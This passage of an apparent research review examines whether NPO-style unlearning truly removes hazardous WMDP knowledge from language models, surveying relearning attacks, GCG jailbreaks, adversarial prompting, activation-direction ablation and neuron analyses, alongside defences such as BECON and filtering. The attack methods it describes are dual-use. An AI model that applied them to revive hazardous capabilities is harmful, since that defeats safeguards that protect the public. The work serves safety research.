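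These are good reasons to distrust a relearning result that has no control. They do less damage to the two 2024 studies. Deeb and Roger measured how much their birthday retraining taught a model with nothing to recover, and the effect was small. Łucki and colleagues ran no such control, but they needed only ten examples, far fewer than the 100 or more in the Phi-1.5 experiment. (Feng and colleagues cite RMU's 62.4% as the result of training on the retain set. It came from the forget set, but the retain-set figure of 61.6% supports the same point.)

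Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, avoids the objection because it uses no training data and so cannot teach the model anything. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2024 paper that *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) cites, reported that quantization can restore forgotten content. Rounding gives nearby numbers the same stored value, so it can erase a small change that unlearning made to a weight.

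### Relearning after NPO

Several groups have retrained NPO models on part of the forget set. Fan, Jia and colleagues did so on WMDP biology with Zephyr-7B in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025). One pass through 20, 40 or 60 examples was enough to make the model produce harmful answers like the original model's. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, September 2025) reported that relearning could reverse NPO's effect on the MUSE news articles after more than 100 training steps.

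Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, repeated the WMDP test in November, again with Zephyr-7B, and averaged three runs. They reported unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy on the biology questions. Converted to accuracy, the NPO model's score rose from 26%, about chance, to 51% after three epochs of relearning, and to 63% when they used 60 examples. The 63% is close to the 64.4% that Łucki and colleagues measured before unlearning.

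None of these three experiments distinguishes recovering the knowledge from teaching it again. On TOFU, a retrained model can serve as the control. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same further training to unlearned and retrained versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must see before it completes the rest exactly, so a model that scores near 1 can recite the answer after seeing almost none of it. The figures are averages over TOFU's three standard tasks.

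| Model | Before | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained, 1B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| NPO, 1B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| RMU, 1B | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Retrained, 3B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| NPO, 3B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| RMU, 3B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Training on both sets raised the retrained models' scores by at most 0.02 and the NPO models' scores by 0.20. New learning therefore explains only a small part of the NPO models' gain. This is the clearest evidence that NPO leaves recoverable knowledge in a model, although the NPO models recovered much less than the RMU models did.

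The share of the NPO model's rise that teaching could explain changes when the further training is more intense. At one such setting on the 10% task, the retrained model's score rose from 0.06 to 0.14 and the NPO model's from 0.09 to 0.27, so teaching could account for about two-fifths of the NPO model's rise.

### Where NPO held up

Chen and colleagues found that relearning depends heavily on the training data, and they conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes it strong. In a separate run on the 10% task, training on the forget and retain sets together raised the NPO model's extraction strength from 0.085 to 0.137. Retain data alone raised it only to 0.097, and paraphrases of the forgotten examples produced no recovery, at 0.084. However, the forgotten examples alone raised it only to 0.093. The run was also short, so the amount of training may matter as well as its content.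 With enough epochs, the knowledge came back with every method they tested.

Li, Chen and colleagues report a stronger result in NPO's favour in *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026). They taught language models to match people's names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of the company's emails. They then trained the models on unrelated text until recall of the addresses fell. To bring the addresses back, they trained each model on its own guesses, without supplying any true records.

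On GPT-2 Medium, this raised recall of 100 target addresses from 42% to 63%. Li and colleagues then applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never seen the addresses, and its recall stayed at 13%. The training had not taught the addresses, so the gain depended on the first model's earlier exposure to them.

The same procedure hardly affected NPO models. Recall of the addresses rose from 71.0% to 71.3% in a model that had undergone mild unlearning, and stayed at 32.0% in one that had undergone stronger unlearning. NPO seems to resist this indirect kind of relearning better than ordinary forgetting does. But the test covers one small model, and the procedure works only when the answers follow a pattern, as email addresses often do. It also failed on random name-address pairs previously memorised by a model that had not been trained with NPO. Li and colleagues did not retrain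 the NPO models on genuine records, so the result does not show that NPO removed the addresses. Both models still gave many of them when asked directly.

*LACUNA* (2026) tested how easily relearning brings back invented personal details such as driving licence numbers and email addresses. SimNPO was the most resistant of the compared methods, tied with a strong baseline that the researchers built themselves. Both leaked the same people's licence numbers, which suggests that some records are harder to unlearn.

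Resistance to relearning can also be a sign that the model no longer works. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests on WMDP, RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models with large changes on general text regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Chen and colleagues saw the same collapse with NPO. Their NPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 24.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before relearning on retain data and 24.6% after it, but its MMLU score was only 25.1%, so it was guessing on general questions too.

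Better initial forgetting also does not guarantee better resistance to further training. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that outscored NPO on TOFU's 5% task by 0.96 to 0.77, on a measure that combines forgetting with answer quality. One epoch of training on the forget set still weakened both this method and PDU, which had also outscored NPO.

### Variants hardened against relearning

The first major repair for NPO came from Fan, Jia and colleagues, who treat relearning as an opponent during unlearning. Relearning changes the parameters, so they look for parameters where no small change undoes the forgetting. If L_f is the forget loss, such as NPO's, and L_r is the retain loss, the objective is

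min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) + λL_r(θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the parameters, ρ is its maximum size, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. This is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that others had developed to help models generalise. Finding the worst change exactly would be too expensive, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. To a first approximation, the forget part becomes

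L_f(θ) + ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖

The second term penalises steep slopes, which pushes the model towards a flat region where small parameter changes have little effect. The guarantee covers only changes up to size ρ, and relearning can move the parameters further than that.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM and related ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE. Smoothing also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, even though SAM is designed to guard against changes to parameters, not prompts. However, the method may greatly reduce a model's utility. Yan and colleagues found that NPO with SAM lost nearly all its utility on the MUSE books as unlearning continued.

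Their own method, PRISM, adds a second kind of smoothing, applied to the model's internal activations. They first train a small classifier (a probe) to tell harmful activations from harmless ones, including activations altered to confuse it. They then train the language model until the probe classifies its activations on forget-set text as harmless. They also smooth an NPO-style loss, as SAM does, and reduce conflicts between the forget and retain gradients. They report better results than earlier methods under both relearning and jailbreaks on WMDP and MUSE. PRISM has a component for each of these attacks, so the results don't test it against attacks it wasn't designed for. A model could also still contain the knowledge even if a probe classifies its activations as harmless.

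The repair from Nguyen and colleagues, called BECON, works on the loss that an attacker would try to reduce. If L_H is the prediction loss on hazardous text, BECON penalises how much one small training step could lower it:

L_H(θ) − L_H(θ − ρ∇L_H(θ)/‖∇L_H(θ)‖) ≈ ρ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

This creates a plateau, where an attacker's first training steps gain little. The formula resembles SAM's penalty, but the choice of loss may matter because NPO's gradient shrinks as its weight W falls. The NPO loss can therefore be nearly flat where the attacker's loss is still steep.

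BECON is also designed to make the attacker's loss surface curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gradient descent tends to be slow on such a surface, because steps small enough for the sharp directions make little progress in the flat ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that uneven curvature is not enough by itself, since the loss can still fall quickly where its gradient is large. They therefore combine it with the plateau.

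With both terms added to NPO, unlearning effectiveness stayed at 0.74 after three epochs of relearning, compared with 0.49 for NPO alone. With 60 relearning examples, it was 0.64, compared with 0.37, meaning that the hardened model answered 36% of the hazardous questions correctly and the model trained with NPO alone answered 63%. This comparison measures only accuracy on hazardous questions, and a broken model would also do badly on those.

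Nguyen and colleagues tested the unlearning version only against fine-tuning on the forget set, the attack that BECON is built to slow. They tested BECON more broadly as a protection for safety training, where it still worked when the harmful training data came from a different source but weakened as training continued. A moderation model flagged 1% of responses to malicious prompts as harmful after 5 epochs of harmful training, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it. Deeb and Roger had earlier found something similar with RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, which failed once they tried a wide enough range of training settings.

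Chen and colleagues propose changing different weights instead of smoothing the loss. Fine-tuning moves a weight only if the training data activates its input, so ordinary text can barely change weights that respond mainly to the forgotten material. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets such weights to zero, whereas NPO's changes were hardly more concentrated in these weights than in others. On the 1-billion-parameter model, training on both the forget and retain sets raised extraction strength to 0.20 after pruning and 0.33 after NPO, at about the same initial utility. The argument about inactive weights is weaker in this test, however, because the attacker has the forgotten text.

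## What NPO leaves in the model, and hazardous knowledge in 2026

When an unlearned model shows knowledge after retraining, there is always some doubt about whether that knowledge was there before the retraining. Several studies from 2026 therefore used other methods to look for remaining knowledge, such as adversarial prompts and inspecting individual neurons. One also measured how much harmless knowledge closely related to its target NPO destroys.

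### WMDP++ and the safe questions next to the hazardous ones

Researchers usually check WMDP unlearning for side effects with MMLU, but few MMLU questions concern microbiology or computer security. A model could lose most of its harmless virology knowledge and still score well on MMLU. In August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya) introduced an extended benchmark, WMDP++, to catch such losses.

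They added 100 "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, which are safe but technically close to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions in each subject into 25 categories and wrote four safe questions per category. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI judges checked the biology ones.

WMDP++ also repeats the hazardous questions under three jailbreaks and records the highest accuracy. One of the three, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses the model's gradients to search for text that changes its answers, so the attacker needs the weights. The other two require only the ability to send prompts. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

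| Subject and method | Hazardous questions | Same, under strongest attack | MMLU | Safe nearby questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, before unlearning | 69.1% | not tested | 60.1% | 100% |
| Biology, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Biology, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Biology, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Cybersecurity, before unlearning | 44.4% | not tested | 60.1% | 97% |
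| Cybersecurity, NPO | 36.2% | 41.7% | 49.0% | 77% |
| Cybersecurity, SimNPO | 27.6% | 38.7% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 26.6% | 26.6% | 23.0% | 25% |

In biology, GCG was the only attack that restored accuracy, recovering about 62% of what NPO had removed. The two prompt-only attacks left the NPO model at 25.3% accuracy, about chance.

The low scores under prompt-only attacks may not mean that the knowledge was inaccessible. Diamant and colleagues also put sample questions and answers before each hazardous question. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B scored exactly 24.74% with three different sets of samples, and the Llama version got the same score with one of them. A model that gave the same letter every time would produce scores like these, and if that happened, the prompts had broken the model's ability to answer at all.

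NPO reduced accuracy on safe biology questions nearly as much as on hazardous ones, leaving about 15% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the safe questions and 10% on the hazardous ones. There were only 100 safe questions, so a score of 36% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is too large to rank NPO against SimNPO but far too small to explain a fall from 100%. The original model's perfect score also suggests that the safe questions were easier than the hazardous ones, which makes the loss look worse.

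NPO was more selective in cybersecurity. Llama still answered 77% of the safe questions correctly after NPO, the best result among the five methods that Diamant and colleagues tested on it, but NPO also lowered accuracy on hazardous questions the least. By the same calculation, it left about 58% of the above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions and 72% on safe ones. The strongest attack then brought accuracy on hazardous questions back to within 3 points of the original.

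NPO's biology results on Zephyr-7B were no better. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 65.9% to 25.3% but rose to 51.7% under attack, while accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 26%. SimNPO kept 67% accuracy on the safe questions, mainly because it removed so little hazardous knowledge that the model still answered 45.6% of the hazardous questions correctly. In cybersecurity, accuracy on the safe questions was 56% after NPO, 62% after SimNPO and 46% after RMU.

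Diamant and colleagues chose settings for the Llama versions by accuracy on hazardous questions and MMLU, without using the boundary questions. A developer who tuned NPO on closely related safe material might do less damage, though the model would probably forget less of the hazardous knowledge.

RMU resisted the attacks best in biology on both models, and in cybersecurity too. On Llama, some of this resistance probably comes from general damage, since the RMU version for cybersecurity scored 23.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The public RMU version of Zephyr is a better test because it scored 57.6% on MMLU, only about a point below the original. The strongest attack raised its biology accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.4%, but its accuracy on safe biology questions was also low, at 47%.

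### Adversarial questions about invented authors

Multiple-choice scores do not show whether a model will write out a fact it was meant to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would do so after they applied four fine-tuning methods to it. They used the 40 questions of TOFU's 1% task.

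A second language model wrote adversarial prompts in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A third, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Adversarial leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.92 | 72.8% |
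| SimNPO | 1.00 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.92 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.77 | 84.3% |

NPO leaked the least, but its leak rate was only about 15 points below that of the model with no unlearning. Its high forget quality is weak evidence that it removed the knowledge, since a high score is easy to get with only 40 questions.

The leak rates are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues did not run the adversarial tests on the retrained model they used to calculate forget quality. It is therefore unclear how many "leaks" the scoring would count in a model that was never trained on the authors.

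The number could be substantial. In a manual check of ten responses, one annotator agreed with the automated verdict on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the scoring had counted a wrong answer as a leak. In one of these, the SimNPO model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. This response scored 0.74, higher than some word-for-word disclosures, so a threshold strict enough to exclude it would also have excluded those disclosures.

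A correct answer can also be a guess rather than recovered knowledge. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery with a SimNPO model that named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model could infer that from the surname.

Other leaks are much harder to attribute to guessing. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style. Guessable questions are also unlikely to account for most of the leaks, because such questions should leak under every method, and NPO's leakage scores had almost no correlation with the other methods' scores (0.03 to 0.12). Noisy scoring would also weaken the correlation, however.

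The study therefore gives good evidence that adversarial prompts can extract some forgotten answers from an NPO model, but it does not reliably estimate how often they do. It also covers only one small model and fictional facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. Plain translations of the same questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 cases, though this count used a different measure, based on word overlap.

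### What happens inside the model

Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* on 23 November 2026 as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme. They looked for hazardous knowledge inside public models unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

Their approach relies on how a neuron affects the rest of a language model. Each neuron in the relevant layers adds a quantity

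a(x)·w

to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Here w is a fixed vector and a(x) is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text x. By comparing the same neuron before and after unlearning, the researchers can see which contributions have grown or shrunk.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives more detail on the results. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. The other test removes the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

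This evidence is useful because some unlearning methods, including NPO, can damage a model's ability to choose a letter, and comparing the answers themselves partly avoids that problem. But a correct answer might still rank first because of its wording, and WMDP has no retrained model to show how often this happens. The figure of 14 also combines all the methods, so we can't tell from it how many are NPO models.

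Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning lowered the scores in two main ways. With GA, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the model apparently works out the answer about halfway through its layers, and later layers near the output then seem to suppress it. A group of neurons already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times with TAR. This would help explain why NPO damages harmless answers, since these neurons respond to harmless questions as well as hazardous ones.

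The other methods work more like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that a particular input triggers. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's internal processing. The methods that did best on the usual letter test belong to this group. When the researchers removed a single direction of change from the model's activations for two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

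凤凰网 also reports that restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some correct answers rank first again in several of the models. This result may not apply to NPO, since the report does not identify the methods used.

RMU's strong WMDP++ scores are compatible with these findings. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text, which resembles the backdoor pattern, and a prompt may fail to stop that disruption even if the knowledge is still in the weights. WMDP++ measures resistance to prompts, so a method can score well without removing any knowledge.

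A project from a BlueDot Impact course, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, supports this reading. It tested public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP biology. The original model scored 73.2%. The project then fine-tuned the unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that could not have taught them the answers to biology questions.

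| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| GA with retain loss | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

RMU regained nearly all of its lost accuracy and NPO about half, although RMU's MMLU score fell slightly. GA's gain is less informative. Its MMLU score more than doubled, so the maths training may just have repaired a broken model.

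The same project also tried to recover the knowledge without fine-tuning. On hazardous text, it measured the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's, and scaled that difference to a vector d of length 1. It then removed the component along d from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

This raised the NPO model's accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4%, recovering about 64% of the lost accuracy. A single direction averaged over many prompts cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so those answers must have come from elsewhere in the model. The result is the best of 16 configurations and probably overstates the effect somewhat, but random directions produced no significant recovery.

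In both NPO results, the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt and did not explain its answers coherently even when its scores rose, so the project warns against treating the scores alone as recovered knowledge. Even for RMU, only 40% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them, compared with 63% of the answers that RMU had got right all along, so unlearning caused much of the incoherence, rather than the recovery method. An NPO model can thus retain enough information to pick the right answer but be unable to explain it. More fine-tuning might repair its writing, but the project did not test this.

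### Never learning the material, or starting again

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead keep the model from learning it. In 2025, researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which has both harmless and harmful applications, from pre-training data. The resulting models did poorly on WMDP biology but matched models trained on unfiltered data on general benchmarks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Relearning attacks on NPO models have restored most of the lost accuracy with as few as ten examples.

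Filtering requires the developer to decide what to exclude before the most expensive stage of training, so removing a hazard discovered later would require a new model. The filter must recognise hazardous material across an enormous collection of text. If it removes too much, the model loses useful knowledge of biology, and general benchmarks could fail to detect that loss, as MMLU does for NPO. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies in a prompt.

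In 2025, researchers also proposed distillation after unlearning. A developer unlearns the material from one model, the teacher, then trains a second model, the student, from random weights to imitate the teacher's outputs. The student therefore has no direct way to acquire knowledge that the teacher holds but does not express, so later fine-tuning should have much less to revive.

This protection depends on what the teacher's outputs reveal. Distillation often trains the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that those probabilities can still favour the right answer even when the teacher fails the multiple-choice test. A student trained on them might learn some of what the teacher was supposed to have forgotten. Training the student only on text the teacher writes would reveal less, but would probably require more text.

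A model trained with NPO would also be a poor teacher because the student would imitate its damaged answers, including its errors on harmless biology. Distillation takes far more compute than NPO, because the developer has to train a second model on a large amount of text. Distillation can still be attractive when a developer already has a capable model and cannot afford to repeat its pre-training on filtered data.

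### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How much protection NPO offers depends on how people access the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users cannot calculate gradients, edit activations or restore neurons. In the WMDP++ biology tests, all the knowledge recovered from the NPO model came from the attack that needed the weights. Diamant and colleagues conclude that unlearned models are relatively safe when attackers lack full access, although another method, ELM, leaked heavily under prompts alone.

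In the TOFU study, Gupta and colleagues extracted answers from NPO models using only prompts. Those models could still write fluently, whereas NPO models for WMDP often cannot. Some of NPO's apparent safety on hazardous biology may therefore depend on damage that no company would accept in a commercial product. A milder version that kept the model useful might leak more.

Fine-tuning services weaken the protection further. Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data, and might screen that data for dangerous material. But training on maths problems, which would pass any such screening, restored about half of the NPO model's lost accuracy. A customer could therefore weaken the unlearning by accident, so a company that relied on NPO would need to repeat its safety tests after every fine-tuning job.

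A developer that hosts its model also has alternatives, such as filtering prompts and answers or giving different users different permissions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio that aims to restrict dual-use capabilities narrowly while letting trusted users keep them. With NPO, a vaccine researcher and an attacker who use the same model face the same loss of virology knowledge, unless the developer also runs the original model for approved users.

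Once people can download the weights, they can use every attack described above, and the developer can neither monitor them nor withdraw the model. NPO may slow down someone with little skill or time, but retraining the model to recover the knowledge takes only a small dataset and modest computing power. If the original model is also public, an attacker can download that instead. Compared with NPO alone, filtering has much stronger evidence as a way to deal with hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model, and distillation has a clearer reason to work.

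The NPO models in these studies are research models, not commercial products. None of the studies reports a released product that uses NPO-style unlearning, but they did not survey developers, so such products may exist.
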